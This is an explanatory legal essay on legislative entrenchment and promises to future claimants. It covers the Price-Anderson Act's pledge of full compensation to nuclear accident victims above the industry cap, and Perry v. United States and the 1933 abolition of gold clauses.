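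A more lasting change came from *Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* (2002), a dispute over a greengrocer's scales, in which Lord Justice Laws wrote: "Ordinary statutes may be impliedly repealed. Constitutional statutes may not." Digestible Notes' *Implied Repeal and Constitutional Statutes cases* points out that this remark was not needed to decide the case, though it has been influential. Laws meant statutes such as the Human Rights Act, which govern the general relationship between citizens and the state. A pledge about one kind of disaster would probably not qualify, and Parliament can still repeal a constitutional statute if it does so in plain words.

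In *Jackson* (2005), supporters of fox hunting challenged the act that banned it, which the Commons had passed without the Lords' consent. The judges upheld the ban, but some questioned Dicey's doctrine. Ekins reports in *Legislative Freedom in the United Kingdom* that Lord Hope said Parliament's freedom to legislate was no longer wholly unqualified. Lord Steyn suggested that Parliament could require a two-thirds majority in both Houses for specific purposes. Such a requirement would suit a compensation pledge well, but it is hard to reconcile with Maugham's ruling, and British courts have yet to enforce one.

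British politicians have shown how easily they can get round a law that requires a supermajority. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 required two-thirds of all members of the Commons to vote for an early election. In October 2019 Boris Johnson's government failed for the third time to reach that number. The next day the Commons passed a short bill setting an election date, which needed only an ordinary majority.

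A British pledge could still make compensation legally due, let victims sue for it, and force a government that wanted to escape it to pass a new act. After a disaster, victims with established claims might also have protection under the European Convention on Human Rights, which treats some such claims as property. British courts can declare that an act breaches the Convention but cannot strike it down. The victims could then go to the European Court of Human Rights, which can order the state to compensate them. Parliament could still cancel the payments under domestic law.

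### Whether legislatures should have this power

Posner and Vermeule argue that legislatures should be able to entrench statutes, within whatever other limits the constitution sets. They say entrenchment lets a government make commitments that others can rely on. For example, a lender might charge a lower interest rate if a future government needed a supermajority to repudiate the debt.

A clause that entrenches part of a statute must also entrench itself. Suppose one clause pledges compensation and a second requires a two-thirds vote to repeal the first. If the second clause doesn't cover itself, a later majority could repeal it and then repeal the pledge. Even if it does, a legislature could leave the statute alone and tax the compensation at 100 percent, or redefine "victim" so that few people qualify. Posner and Vermeule accept that such evasion is possible, but reply that judges already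 have to detect evasion of constitutions and tax laws.

Posner and Vermeule's main argument is that every legislature constrains its successors anyway. They compare two ways of keeping bicycles out of a park. One legislature bans them and requires a two-thirds vote to lift the ban. Another replaces the smooth paths with gravel, and a later majority that would like to allow cycling is unwilling to pay for new concrete. The later majority doesn't get the cycling it wants in either case, yet nobody thinks the gravel is unconstitutional. Posner and Vermeule add that a legislature also decides something for its successors when it sets a date for a law to expire.

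The comparison between gravel paths and a two-thirds rule is clever but incomplete, because a later majority can pay for smooth paths but can't pay to escape the two-thirds rule. Serkin's *Public Entrenchment through Private Law* shows how much this difference matters in American local government. Cities routinely bind their successors with long contracts, land restrictions and debt, but a later council can often escape by paying damages or by compulsorily buying back what an earlier one gave away. Serkin would judge each commitment by weighing the value of people's reliance on it against the loss of flexibility.

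Posner and Vermeule's best working example of entrenchment is weaker now than when they wrote in 2002. Senate rules require 60 votes to end debate on most bills, and a further rule keeps the rules in force from one Congress to the next unless senators change them in the prescribed way. In 2002 Posner and Vermeule could say that later senators had obeyed these rules. But in 2013 a simple majority of senators voted to reinterpret the 60-vote requirement so that it no longer applied to most nominations, and in 2017 another majority did the same for Supreme Court nominations.

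No court enforced the Senate rule, and Posner and Vermeule take no position on whether courts should enforce entrenched statutes. They maintain that a repeal in breach of one would be illegal either way. Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, replies that this omission makes their case incoherent as both law and policy. The omission would matter to disaster victims because, if the legislature illegally repealed the pledge to compensate them and no court set the repeal aside, they would go unpaid.

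Sterk also objects that entrenchment lets one generation burden another and gives interest groups a chance to lock in favours. Roberts and Chemerinsky defended the old rule too, in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (2003). Chemerinsky and Catherine Fisk had already argued, in a 1997 article on the Senate's rules, that entrenchment stops legislatures from adapting and voters from governing themselves. Posner and Vermeule answered that the same objection would condemn any binding constitution. Serkin observes that this debate has mostly concerned the prospect of Congress permanently fixing its policy on abortion or the death penalty.

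Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, consider entrenched statutes unconstitutional but take a middle position on whether they are good policy. They worry that a bare majority could use them to pass what amount to constitutional amendments. In their view, a law that takes a supermajority to repeal should generally need the same supermajority to pass, because wide agreement makes a bad law less likely. By that test, a compensation pledge might merit entrenchment if two-thirds of legislators supported it, but not if it passed by one vote.

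### Later taxpayers and the thirty-year bond

Most of these writers had other kinds of law in mind, and their arguments carry different weight when applied to a pledge to disaster victims. If a government takes out an ordinary loan, such as by selling $42 billion of thirty-year bonds to build a railway, people who are now too young to vote will have to repay it. Few people would call that an abuse, because the lenders handed over money, everyone knew the amount, and the later taxpayers inherit a railway. American courts also give bondholders some protection against repudiation.

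The pledge to the imaginary plant's neighbours is in some ways harder on later taxpayers. They will probably owe nothing, but if the accident happens they will owe $42 billion for a plant whose benefits may have gone mostly to their parents. The damage could also be several times what was expected, and the accident could happen during a war or recession.

That generation would, however, bear the loss even if it cancelled the pledge, because the accident destroys homes and harms people's health whatever the statute provides. The pledge determines only how people share the loss. Spread evenly over 150 million taxpayers, $42 billion is $280 each. Without compensation, 84,000 victims would lose $500,000 each, and many of them would have had no more say in the promise than the taxpayers did. Sterk's complaint about fairness between generations is therefore weaker here than against, say, an entrenched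 tax cut.

His complaint about interest groups is stronger. Companies with a liability cap gain from a pledge to victims because it makes the cap easier to defend. If they pay nothing for the state's backing, an unrepealable pledge could lock in a subsidy to them. The flexibility objection also still applies, at least to a pledge with no upper limit. But a promise to pay a stated sum would be very close to a bond if the companies had paid a fair premium for it.

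### Laws that last without legal protection

Some ordinary laws become almost impossible to repeal despite the rule against binding successors. In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish formal entrenchment, such as a two-thirds requirement, from functional entrenchment, in which politicians make repeal harder by changing political conditions. They can pass policies that strengthen their allies, change who belongs to the electorate, or hand decisions to courts, agencies and international bodies. Courts police formal entrenchment but mostly ignore the functional kind, though Levinson and Sachs doubt that the distinction has a firm justification.

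Social Security, the American public pension, has lasted since 1935 even though Congress is free to change it. Franklin Roosevelt insisted on financing it through workers' own payroll contributions, so that "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". The contributions did not create a contract, and in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) the Supreme Court held that workers have no property right in future benefits and that Congress can change them. The programme has survived because tens of millions of voters receive a payment every month and others believe they have paid for theirs. Congress has still reduced benefits, for instance by voting in 1983 to raise the retirement age gradually from 65 to 67.

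Formal protection also depends on politics. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks how constitutions become secure against people who want to change or ignore them, since the text cannot enforce itself. A two-thirds rule protects victims only if politicians expect trouble for breaking it. A law's long survival doesn't prove that it is secure, because it may be that nobody has yet had a strong reason to repeal it.

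Social Security is hard to repeal in practice, but it is difficult to give a pledge to catastrophe victims the same protection because the pledge pays nobody in an ordinary year. A liability cap is much easier to protect, because companies benefit from it every year and employ lobbyists to defend it. If companies lost their cap whenever the legislature weakened the pledge, they would have a reason to defend the pledge too.

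## The Price-Anderson pledge on claims above the cap

The Price-Anderson Act contains the American pledge to nuclear victims and also caps the industry's liability. Congress passed it in 1957 because private companies would not build reactors if a single accident could bankrupt them. No American accident has tested the pledge, though Japan had to act on a similar clause after Fukushima. The largest set of American claims followed the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, and the Congressional Research Service puts the payments at about $71 million.

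### Where the industry's money stops

If an accident at a large reactor harms the public, the plant's own liability insurance pays first, up to $500 million. Once claims exceed that amount, the operators of all 95 large American reactors must contribute equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. If that is still too little, they owe a surcharge of up to 5 percent. These sources came to about $16.3 billion in February 2025, so an accident with $100 billion in claims would leave about $83.7 billion dependent on the pledge.

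| Source of money in a $100 billion accident | Amount |
|---|---|
| Insurance on the damaged plant | $0.5 billion |
| Contributions from 95 reactors | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 percent | $0.8 billion |
| Losses above the cap, left to the pledge | $83.7 billion |

The industry's share would take more than six years to collect, because no operator has to contribute more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, or about $2.3 billion a year across the industry. To pay victims sooner, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, can ask Congress for an advance and repay it from later contributions. Victims might therefore need a vote in Congress even for money below the cap.

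A cost of $100 billion is not an extreme assumption. *Promise, Peril, and Procedure* (Dobbins 2019) reports estimates of Fukushima's cost that range from under $100 billion to nearly $500 billion. If an American accident cost as much as the higher estimate, the nuclear industry would cover about 3 cents of every dollar.

### What Congress promised

The pledge is one long sentence in section 2210(e)(2) of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. It applies when the damage from a nuclear accident exceeds the cap, and it begins "the Congress will". It therefore promises action by a future Congress and does not create a debt of the United States. Congress did create such a debt when it wrote that the government "shall pay" the health insurers.

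Congress pledges to "thoroughly review the particular incident" and then to "take whatever action is determined to be necessary". The sentence doesn't specify who determines this, but presumably Congress does. It lists approving compensation plans and appropriating funds only as examples of possible action. On these words alone, a later Congress could review the accident and conclude that the industry's $16.3 billion was enough.

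The rest of the sentence narrows that freedom considerably, because the action must be whatever is necessary "to provide full and prompt compensation to the public for all public liability claims". On the most natural reading, Congress can choose how to compensate the victims but has already promised to compensate them in full. The promise of "prompt" compensation is weaker because it sets no deadline.

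"Public liability" means legal liability arising from the accident or from a precautionary evacuation. It excludes damage to the plant and losses that nobody is legally responsible for. A family whose house is contaminated would have a claim, but a hotel fifty miles away that loses guests because tourists are nervous might not.

The pledge doesn't specify a fund or an amount. The next paragraph of the statute preserves Congress's right to raise the money by taxing reactor operators. If Congress charged them the whole $83.7 billion, they would owe about $880 million per reactor, more than five times their maximum contribution under the cap. The industry would have a strong reason to oppose such a tax, so the money would more likely come from general taxpayers.

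### From the accident to a vote

The act also sets out a procedure for keeping the promise. After an accident whose damage is likely to exceed the cap, the NRC, or the Department of Energy for accidents at its own sites, surveys the causes and extent of the damage. The agency must report "expeditiously" to Congress, the courts and the public, but has no fixed deadline.

A federal district court can then find, at the request of an insurer or anyone else with an interest, that claims may exceed the cap. After that, payments to victims can total no more than 15 percent of the cap until the court approves more. That limit is currently about $2.4 billion. The court must also approve a plan for distributing the industry's money that reserves some for people whose illnesses have not yet been discovered.

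Once the court makes its finding, the President has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the losses above the cap, suggestions for raising the money, and one or more compensation plans. Together, the plans must provide full and prompt compensation for all valid claims. The President can also recommend setting money aside for people who fall ill later.

The Senate then has 60 days to pass a resolution approving a plan. The count excludes breaks of more than three days by either house. If a committee has not reported the resolution after 20 days, any senator who supports it can move to remove it from the committee. Senators can debate the resolution for no more than ten hours and cannot amend it.

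These limits would help victims because a compensation plan would need only a simple majority, not the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. A single senator from the affected state could force a vote, at least on whether to take up the plan.

The fast procedure covers only the Senate, however. The House receives the plan on the same day but has no deadline for considering it, and its leaders could leave it in committee. Since the measure is a joint resolution, it needs the approval of both houses and normally the President's signature, so the House could stop the plan by not voting on it.

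Even if the resolution passed, it might not release any money. Its prescribed wording only approves a numbered plan, and the pledge lists approving plans and appropriating funds as separate actions. Congress would probably also have to pass an appropriation, without the protection of the fast procedure.

How the President divides the money could also matter, because each resolution can approve only one plan. Suppose the President sends one plan with $60 billion for homes and businesses and another with $23.7 billion for future cancers, which together would satisfy the requirement of full compensation. The Senate could approve the first and reject the second, and most of the people denied compensation would not yet know they were victims.

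If the 60 days pass without a vote, the plan does not count as approved. Congress can still pass an ordinary bill, but it faces no penalty if it does nothing. The Senate can also abandon the fast procedure, because the statute recognises its constitutional right to change its rules "at any time".

### How the promise developed

In the mid-1950s, private insurers would cover only about $60 million per plant. Congress added up to $500 million of federal indemnity and capped total liability at the sum of the two. The original Price-Anderson Act contained no promise to compensate victims for losses above that cap.

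The $500 million figure had little basis in evidence. According to Dobbins, a congressional staff director and Senator Clinton Anderson, one of the act's two sponsors, chose it because it was halfway between zero and a billion dollars. Anderson said he wanted a figure that "would not frighten the country or the Congress to death". A 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, estimated that property damage could reach $7 billion.

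Congress added the pledge in 1975, in the same law that began to shift the cost of accidents from taxpayers to the industry. The law required each reactor owner to contribute between $2 million and $5 million after a serious accident, and the federal share shrank as private cover grew. By 1978 the government would have paid only $105 million towards a $560 million accident, according to an opinion by Chief Justice Warren Burger. Congress was therefore reducing its legally enforceable obligation for losses below the cap while making a political promise about losses above it.

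Congress originally made a vague promise to do whatever it "deemed necessary and appropriate to protect the public from the consequences" of a disaster. A later Congress could have kept that promise by providing medical care and temporary housing, without paying anyone for a lost home.

In 1988, two years after the Chernobyl disaster, Congress replaced the earlier wording with a promise of "full and prompt compensation" and added the Senate procedure. It also moved the main duty to propose compensation from the regulator to the President, and created a commission to study how to compensate victims fully. By then the cap had reached about $7 billion, equal to the highest damage estimate made in 1957.

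Later renewals did not change the pledge. In 2024 Congress extended the authority to offer indemnities until the end of 2065, but the pledge has no expiry date. Congress has not updated the procedure either, and the prescribed form for a Senate resolution still has a blank for a year beginning with "19".

### The contracts in the same law

The same section of the U.S. Code requires officials to sign indemnity contracts with companies. Under subsection (d), the Secretary of Energy must indemnify contractors that run risky nuclear operations, now up to $16.6 billion per accident. Under subsection (c), the NRC must indemnify operators that carry less than $560 million of cover. In practice, this now means small reactors, because the industry pool gives large commercial reactors far more cover than that.

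Unlike the pledge, these contracts commit the government to pay. Each names the company it protects and sets a maximum amount. Officials normally may not commit money that Congress has not yet appropriated, but subsection (j) exempts the nuclear indemnities from that rule. An official can therefore create a legal obligation today that a later Congress will have to fund. If the government refused to pay, the company could sue for breach of contract.

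The companies also pay a standard fee of $30 a year for every thousand kilowatts of a reactor's thermal capacity. For a small reactor of 250,000 kilowatts, the fee would be $7,500 a year, which is very low for federal cover worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But because the companies pay for this cover under a contract, they are in much the same position as the policyholders in *Lynch*.

Some victims benefit from the companies' contracts with the Energy Department. If an accident at one of the department's sites did $10 billion of damage, the department would have to cover what its contractor owed the neighbours. If the damage reached $100 billion, the neighbours would depend on the pledge for the last $83.4 billion.

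Congress knew how to write an enforceable promise, since it wrote several in this section. It understandably treated the pledge differently, because the indemnities have ceilings, whereas an enforceable promise of full compensation would have exposed the Treasury to an unlimited bill. But that risk does not explain why Congress offered victims no contract or guaranteed fund for a fixed amount above the cap.

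### How the pledge helped to save the cap

In 1973 an environmental group, a trade union and forty people who lived near two planned nuclear plants in North and South Carolina sued the Duke Power Company and the federal regulator. They asked the court to declare the act unconstitutional. The trial judge, James McMillan, heard four days of evidence and toured one of the plants, which was about 17 miles from Charlotte. He set out his findings in *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977).

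The witnesses disagreed about the risk. The government's Reactor Safety Study estimated that each reactor had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of an accident causing $14 billion of property damage. Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, testified that the study's estimates for a core melt were too optimistic by a factor of about ten. McMillan refused to choose between the estimates, writing that "the court is not a bookie". He found that, on either side's figures, an accident exceeding the $560 million cap was a real possibility.

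He also found that the companies probably could not have built the plants without the act. In the 1950s, a vice president of General Electric had told Congress that without suitable legislation he would recommend halting work on one reactor. Duke's vice president testified that the company would try to go ahead without the act, but that several suppliers would refuse to take part.

McMillan ruled that the cap was unconstitutional. In his view, it bore no rational relation to the likely damage, encouraged carelessness and gave victims nothing worthwhile in exchange. Companies had to give up some legal defences after a serious accident, but he thought North Carolina law would have made them liable without proof of negligence anyway. He also objected that the cap placed the cost of nuclear power on whoever happened to be injured. He quoted the pledge in full but found no "reasonable certainty"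 that victims would be justly compensated.

The Supreme Court reversed his decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978). It treated the cap as an economic regulation, which courts uphold unless it is arbitrary or irrational. The justices accepted for the sake of argument that $560 million might not cover every accident. They upheld the figure because they considered a larger accident extremely unlikely and because Congress had committed to act if one occurred.

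The Court relied on the pledge again when it considered what victims received in exchange for losing the right to sue for damages above the cap. Without the cap, they might have won a huge judgment against a utility that soon ran out of money. The Court held that an assured fund, together with the "statutory commitment" to further action, was a fair substitute. All nine justices agreed on the result, though three thought the courts should not have decided the case.

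McMillan and the Supreme Court considered the same vague 1975 wording. McMillan asked how certain victims could be of payment, while the Supreme Court asked only whether Congress had acted reasonably. The pledge was strong enough to meet the Supreme Court's test, so the companies' cap was secure without any court having to decide whether victims could enforce the pledge.

The decision may nevertheless give the industry a reason to defend the pledge. If Congress repealed it, or refused to pay after an accident, opponents of the cap could argue that the cap had lost part of its constitutional justification. They might well lose, because the Court also gave weight to other benefits for victims, such as not having to prove fault. But companies that value the cap would take some risk by lobbying against the pledge.

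The Court left open one possible route to payment. The plaintiffs had argued that a nuclear accident would take their property without just compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids, and that the government would be responsible because the plants would not exist without the act. The Court replied that people could still bring such a claim under the Tucker Act, which allows certain lawsuits against the United States for money. It put off deciding whether an accident would count as a taking until "another day".

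If a court answered yes, owners of ruined property could obtain judgments payable without a new vote in Congress. They would have a difficult case, because a private company would have caused the damage. It is also unclear whether people who became ill could make the same claim. Justice Potter Stewart suggested in *Duke Power* that the right to full compensation for an injury might itself be property, but the Court did not rule on the point.

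### Whether the pledge could be enforced

Dobbins argues that no court is likely to enforce the pledge. The act gives an uncompensated victim no clear legal ground for challenging Congress's failure to approve a plan. A victim who sued anyway would be asking judges to order legislators to spend public money, and the Constitution gives Congress control over appropriations.

Dobbins expects a court to dismiss such a case as a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches or that judges have no workable standard for deciding. Dobbins argues that both grounds apply because the act does not define how much money full compensation requires.

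The point about standards is weaker, because the pledge has referred to legal claims since 1988, and courts routinely put a value on injuries, contaminated houses and lost income. The point about appropriations is much harder to answer, because even if judges could calculate the $83.7 billion exactly, they would still need a law that made the government owe it. Congress could also repeal the pledge before anyone sued, since one legislature cannot bind the next.

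Dobbins calls the exchange of enforceable claims for this promise "a rather poor trade", but acknowledges that Congress would face great political pressure to help soon after an accident. The case for the pledge rests on that pressure. Without a promise, legislators could choose whatever amount of relief was convenient. Under the act, the President has to publish an estimate of the shortfall and propose a way to cover all of it. A Congress that offered $20 billion would then have to explain why it was not paying the other $63.7 billion that its predecessors had promised.

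The procedure also makes it harder for legislators to avoid responsibility. Senators could not leave the plan in committee if even one supporter insisted on bringing it up, and they could not quietly weaken it by amendment. The Supreme Court's reliance on the pledge would give victims another public argument, although not a legal right. These pressures seem real, but they are much weaker in the House than in the Senate.

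If Congress does nothing after the $100 billion accident and the court divides the industry's money in proportion to losses, a family that has lost $500,000 will receive about $81,000 over several years. If each dollar paid leaves the government 50 cents worse off, as in the earlier example, covering the remaining $83.7 billion would mean a net loss of about $42 billion. The government would therefore pay only if refusing led to at least as large a loss.

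During the first year, attention to the President's plan and the Senate vote might make it too politically difficult for Congress to refuse compensation. People who fell ill long afterwards would depend on whatever reserve the original plan had created, and the act does not require the President to propose another plan if that reserve runs out.

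## What Perry v. United States protects and what it leaves open

In *Perry v. United States*, the Supreme Court considered a promise that Congress made to lenders during the First World War and cancelled during the Depression. Eight of the nine justices thought Congress had no power to cancel it, yet the lender who sued recovered nothing. The case contains the Court's strongest statement that one Congress can bind the next to pay money, but it also shows that such a statement may do little to help the person who is owed.

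### From gold coin to paper dollars

The United States paid for part of World War I by selling Liberty bonds to the public. John Perry owned a $10,000 bond issued in 1918. It promised repayment "in United States gold coin of the present standard of value", which at the time meant 25.8 grains of gold, nine-tenths pure, for each dollar. This kind of promise, called a gold clause, protected lenders if the government later reduced the amount of gold in a dollar.

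As a candidate for president, Franklin Roosevelt defended the gold promise and called it a "covenant", according to Dam's *From the Gold Clause Cases to the Gold Commission*. In April 1933, a month after taking office, he ordered people to sell their gold to the government at $20.67 an ounce and banned most gold exports. He wanted to raise farm prices by making the dollar cheaper, but with gold clauses in force, a cheaper dollar would have increased what debtors owed. On June 5, Congress passed a joint resolution that let debtors repay any debt "dollar for dollar" in ordinary currency, whatever the contract promised. The resolution covered existing debts, including the government's own. A month earlier, the Treasury had issued more than $550 million of notes that promised payment in gold.

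The administration estimated that gold clauses covered $120 billion of debt, of which the federal government owed $20 billion. National income was about $66 billion. In January 1934 Roosevelt cut the dollar's gold content to 15 5/21 grains, which raised the price of an ounce of gold to $35.

The Treasury had called in Perry's bond for early repayment in April 1934. When he presented it that May, he asked for gold coins of the old weight. The Treasury refused, so he asked for the equivalent in new dollars. His 10,000 old dollars contained 258,000 grains of gold, which came to $16,931.25 at the new weight. The Treasury offered him $10,000. Perry sued and argued his own case in the Supreme Court.

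### Why Congress could not cancel the promise

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Perry v. United States* (1935), the government's lawyers relied on the rule against binding successors. They cited *Newton*, the case about the courthouse in Canfield, and argued that earlier Congresses could not restrict the 1933 Congress's control of money. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes rejected this argument.

He began with the purpose of the gold clause, which was to assure lenders that they would not lose money if the currency depreciated. He reasoned that if Congress could cancel that assurance, it could also cancel the amount owed, and the credit of the United States would be "an illusory pledge".

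The Constitution gives Congress the power to borrow money "on the credit of the United States". In Hughes's view, a promise to repay has to bind the borrower or there is no credit to borrow on, so the power to borrow includes the power to make a binding promise. Congress also has the power to regulate the value of money, but Hughes held that it could not use that power to destroy obligations it had created by borrowing.

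The government had argued that no sovereign can sign away its sovereign powers. Hughes replied that in the United States the people are sovereign, and that Congress has only the powers they gave it in the Constitution. On this reasoning, the Constitution bound both the Congress of 1917 and the Congress of 1933, and the earlier Congress did not bind the later one by its own authority. Each legislature can still decide where courthouses go, as *Newton* held, because no part of the Constitution depends on their staying in one place.

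Hughes then turned to section 4 of the Fourteenth Amendment, adopted after the Civil War, under which the validity of the public debt "shall not be questioned". The government contended that "validity" meant only the debt's existence and that the gold clause was a separate matter. Hughes read the section more broadly, as covering bonds issued long after the war and "whatever concerns the integrity of the public obligations". But he used it only to confirm a conclusion he had already drawn from the borrowing power.

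The joint resolution was therefore unconstitutional as it applied to federal bonds. On the same day, the Court upheld it for private bonds, because private contracts are subject to Congress's power over money.

### Why Perry received only $10,000

Hughes treated Perry's claim as an ordinary claim for breach of contract, in which a claimant can recover only his actual loss. If the Treasury had paid Perry in gold coins, he could not have exported them without a licence, and there was no free market for gold inside the country. He could legally have bought no more with the coins than with $10,000 in paper money. Hughes observed that Perry had not tried to show any loss of buying power, and concluded that paying him $16,931.25 would be "an unjustified enrichment".

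Prices had fallen a long way since the war. The government told the Court that a bondholder who received the gold value in 1934 could buy 2.87 times as much as the original loan would have bought in 1918. By those figures, the $10,000 the Treasury offered for Perry's bond would buy about 70 percent more than it would have in 1918.

One objection is that the gold was worth no more than paper to Perry only because the government had made it so. Justice James McReynolds wrote for the four dissenters in *Gold Clause Cases*, "Default is thus made both easy and safe!" He thought the damages were easy to calculate, since the bond specified a weight of gold and the Treasury was buying gold at a known price. Congress had already done a similar calculation for another creditor in June 1934, when it approved a credit of $23,862,750.78 for the government of the Philippines to make up for the lost gold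 value of its deposits in American banks.

Justice Harlan Stone cast the fifth vote against Perry but agreed only with the result. He deplored the government's refusal to keep its promise, but thought the government had lawfully used its power over money to free itself, just as it had freed private debtors. He saw no reason for the Court to announce that government bonds had any special protection, and wrote that it would not help Perry "to be assured that he has an inviolable right".

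Only three justices therefore joined Hughes's account of why the promise was binding, although the four dissenters also believed that Congress could not cancel it. Because Perry lost anyway, a later court could dismiss Hughes's account as unnecessary to the decision. Time's *SUPREME COURT*, a news report on the ruling, said the bondholders had "the right but no legal opportunity to collect".

The ruling on damages threatens disaster victims less than it first appears, because it depended on the government's control over the value of what it had promised. If a statute entitles a family to $500,000 and the government pays nothing, the family has lost $500,000, and restrictions on gold will not reduce that loss. The danger is greater where the state promises something other than money. If it promised replacement land, for example, it could later forbid building there and argue that the family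 lost little by not receiving it.

### Right and remedy

According to Constituting America's *Gold Clause Cases (1935)*, Roosevelt had prepared a radio address in case he lost, announcing that the government would go on dealing with its creditors as if the Court had never ruled. Even a court order might therefore not have gotten Perry his money.

Hughes's reasoning also left the Treasury at risk, because it rested on the economic conditions of 1934. If a free market in gold returned, another bondholder might be able to prove a loss. In June, Roosevelt (1935) asked Congress, in *Message to Congress on Gold Clauses in Government Bonds*, to withdraw its consent to such lawsuits. He called permission to sue the government "an act of grace" and complained that "a handful of private litigants" hoped to profit at the public's expense. In return, he proposed letting any holder of a gold-clause bond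 take its face value in cash at once or exchange it for an ordinary bond with the same interest rate and maturity.

Congress withdrew its consent on August 27. It made exceptions for suits begun by January 1, 1936, and for people who claimed no more than the face value of their bonds. The withdrawal is still part of the U.S. Code.

The legal basis for this step came from *Lynch*, the 1934 case about soldiers' insurance, in which Justice Louis Brandeis distinguished the right to be paid from the remedy of suing for payment. When a contract is between private parties, a law that removes the remedy damages the contract itself. But permission to sue the United States is a privilege that Congress can withdraw, even from someone who paid for it. Brandeis added that Congress could remove every remedy, both in court and through officials, without necessarily repudiating the debt, because it could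 arrange payment directly as long as it still recognised what it owed.

The soldiers' families won partly because Congress had drafted the Economy Act carelessly. The clause meant to abolish their policies was thirteen words long and didn't mention lawsuits. Brandeis considered whether the Court should at least read it as barring lawsuits, which Congress could lawfully have done. He refused because he found no sign that Congress would have chosen to leave the families with a valid claim and no court to hear it. The following year, Congress chose to leave its bondholders in that position.

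Some bondholders sued for interest instead. The Treasury could call in Liberty bonds before they matured, and interest stopped on the date it named. These bondholders argued that the Treasury could not validly call in a bond while refusing to pay its gold value, so they were still owed interest. One company sued over a single coupon worth $1.07. Congress had not barred these claims, because they were for the face value of the coupons in current dollars.

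In *Smyth v. United States* (1937), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the bondholders. Justice Benjamin Cardozo held that the Treasury's notice had set a new date for repayment, and that interest ended on that date however much they turned out to be owed. He expressly did not decide whether *Perry* was correct. Stone, writing separately, would have upheld the 1933 resolution for government bonds as well. He could not see how a promise that the state was free to make unenforceable could limit its power over money. Three dissenters accused the majority of upholding "patent repudiation".

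Stone's argument seriously challenges the distinction between right and remedy. A right without a remedy still has some value, because a government that admits a debt is under pressure to pay it. For decades after 1863, Congress could refuse to fund court judgments but almost never did. In the gold cases, however, the government did not admit owing more than face value, so the bondholders' right put almost no pressure on it.

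### What the repudiation cost the government

*The U.S. Debt Restructuring of 1933* (Edwards, Longstaff and Garcia Marin, 2015) found no significant change in demand at Treasury auctions after Congress abolished the gold clause, controlling for the type of debt, the size of the offer and other features. If reputation keeps governments honest, lenders should have punished the United States. In the auctions studied, from 1930 to 1936, investors applied for 5.23 times as much debt as the Treasury offered before the abolition and 5.93 times as much afterwards. The Treasury had meanwhile begun to sell more long-term bonds, which were popular.

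They also checked whether investors kept lending after losing their gold clauses. In October 1933 the Treasury called in $1.9 billion of Liberty bonds from the series Perry owned, and holders exchanged 91 percent of them for new bonds without the clause. Across all such exchanges, losing the clause reduced the share of bonds exchanged by about seven percentage points, which was less than the reduction when the Treasury had called the bonds in early.

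Edwards and colleagues compared the yields on similar bonds with and without gold clauses. Investors who thought the clause might still be worth something would accept a lower yield on a bond that had it. The difference averaged only 4.26 basis points, or about four hundredths of a percentage point.

| Period | Extra yield on bonds without a gold clause |
|---|---|
| August 1933 to January 1934, before the devaluation | About zero |
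| January 31 to December 1934, after the devaluation | 4.8 basis points |
| January 1 to February 17, 1935, around the Supreme Court hearing | Almost 9 basis points |
| February 18 to May 1935, after the ruling | 8.4 basis points |

The difference hardly fell after Perry lost, so investors were still paying a little for a promise that Congress had declared void. Some may have expected the country to return to gold or the Court to reverse its decision.

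By a rough calculation, repudiation was far cheaper on these figures than honouring the gold clauses. About $12 billion of federal debt still had the clauses when the Court heard the case, and honouring them in full would have cost about $8.3 billion more than face value. An extra 8.4 basis points of interest on the entire federal debt of $28.5 billion would have cost about $24 million a year.

But this comparison could miss a general loss of trust, which would have raised the yields on both kinds of bonds. Edwards and colleagues found one sign of such a loss. After June 1933, yields on British, French and Swiss bonds payable in dollars fell by hundreds of basis points, while American yields stayed roughly level. They interpret this as investors moving their money to safer borrowers. If American yields would otherwise have fallen too, the repudiation cost the Treasury far more than an estimate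 based on the small gap between its own bonds' yields would show.

Kroszner (1998), in *Is it Better to Forgive than to Receive?*, studied how prices moved when the Court announced its decision. Shares in companies with debt rose 5 percent that day, compared with 3.5 percent for companies without debt, according to Chicago Booth's summary of the study, *Is It Better to Forgive than Receive?* Corporate bonds rose by an average of 0.89 percent, even though their owners had just lost any chance of the gold premium, and bonds of the weakest companies rose most. Kroszner argues that many companies could not have survived a 69 percent increase in their debts, and that lenders gained more from avoiding a wave of bankruptcies than they lost on the gold clause. Government bonds with gold clauses fell because investors had little doubt that the government could afford to pay.

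The uncertainty before the ruling may itself have reduced investment. Gomes, Kilic and Plante (2019), in *Leverage Risk and Investment*, found that companies with more to lose if the courts restored gold clauses cut investment more sharply in 1933 and 1934. Their investment recovered after the decision.

Scholars still argue over whether to call the episode a default. According to the Cato Institute's review, *American Default*, this is one of the main questions in Edwards's 2018 book. In their earlier paper, Edwards and colleagues suggest that investors forgave the government because they considered its action excusable in an emergency. If that is right, it is bad for disaster victims, because a government that breaks a compensation pledge will usually be facing an emergency too, and its lenders may be just as forgiving, especially if it is still paying them.

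### Section 4 and the debt limit

Section 4 attracted little attention for decades after *Perry*. Interest revived in 2011, 2013 and 2023, when the government came close to the limit Congress sets on Treasury borrowing and some lawyers urged the president to invoke section 4 and keep borrowing. Barack Obama and Joe Biden both declined, so the courts never had to decide whether borrowing past the limit would be lawful.

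The law professor Laurence Tribe warned in 2011 against reading section 4 to forbid anything that put the debt at risk, since that could make an ordinary tax cut unconstitutional. Charles (2013), in *The Debt Limit and the Constitution*, defended a broad reading, under which the government violates section 4 if it creates substantial doubt about the public debt, even without defaulting. Buchanan and Dorf (2012), in *How to Choose the Least Unconstitutional Option*, relied more on the separation of powers. They argued that a president who cannot obey all of Congress's laws on spending, taxes and borrowing should break the borrowing limit, because doing so takes the least authority from Congress. Their argument would help anyone whose payments Congress has already ordered, not only bondholders, but it would not stop Congress from repealing the order.

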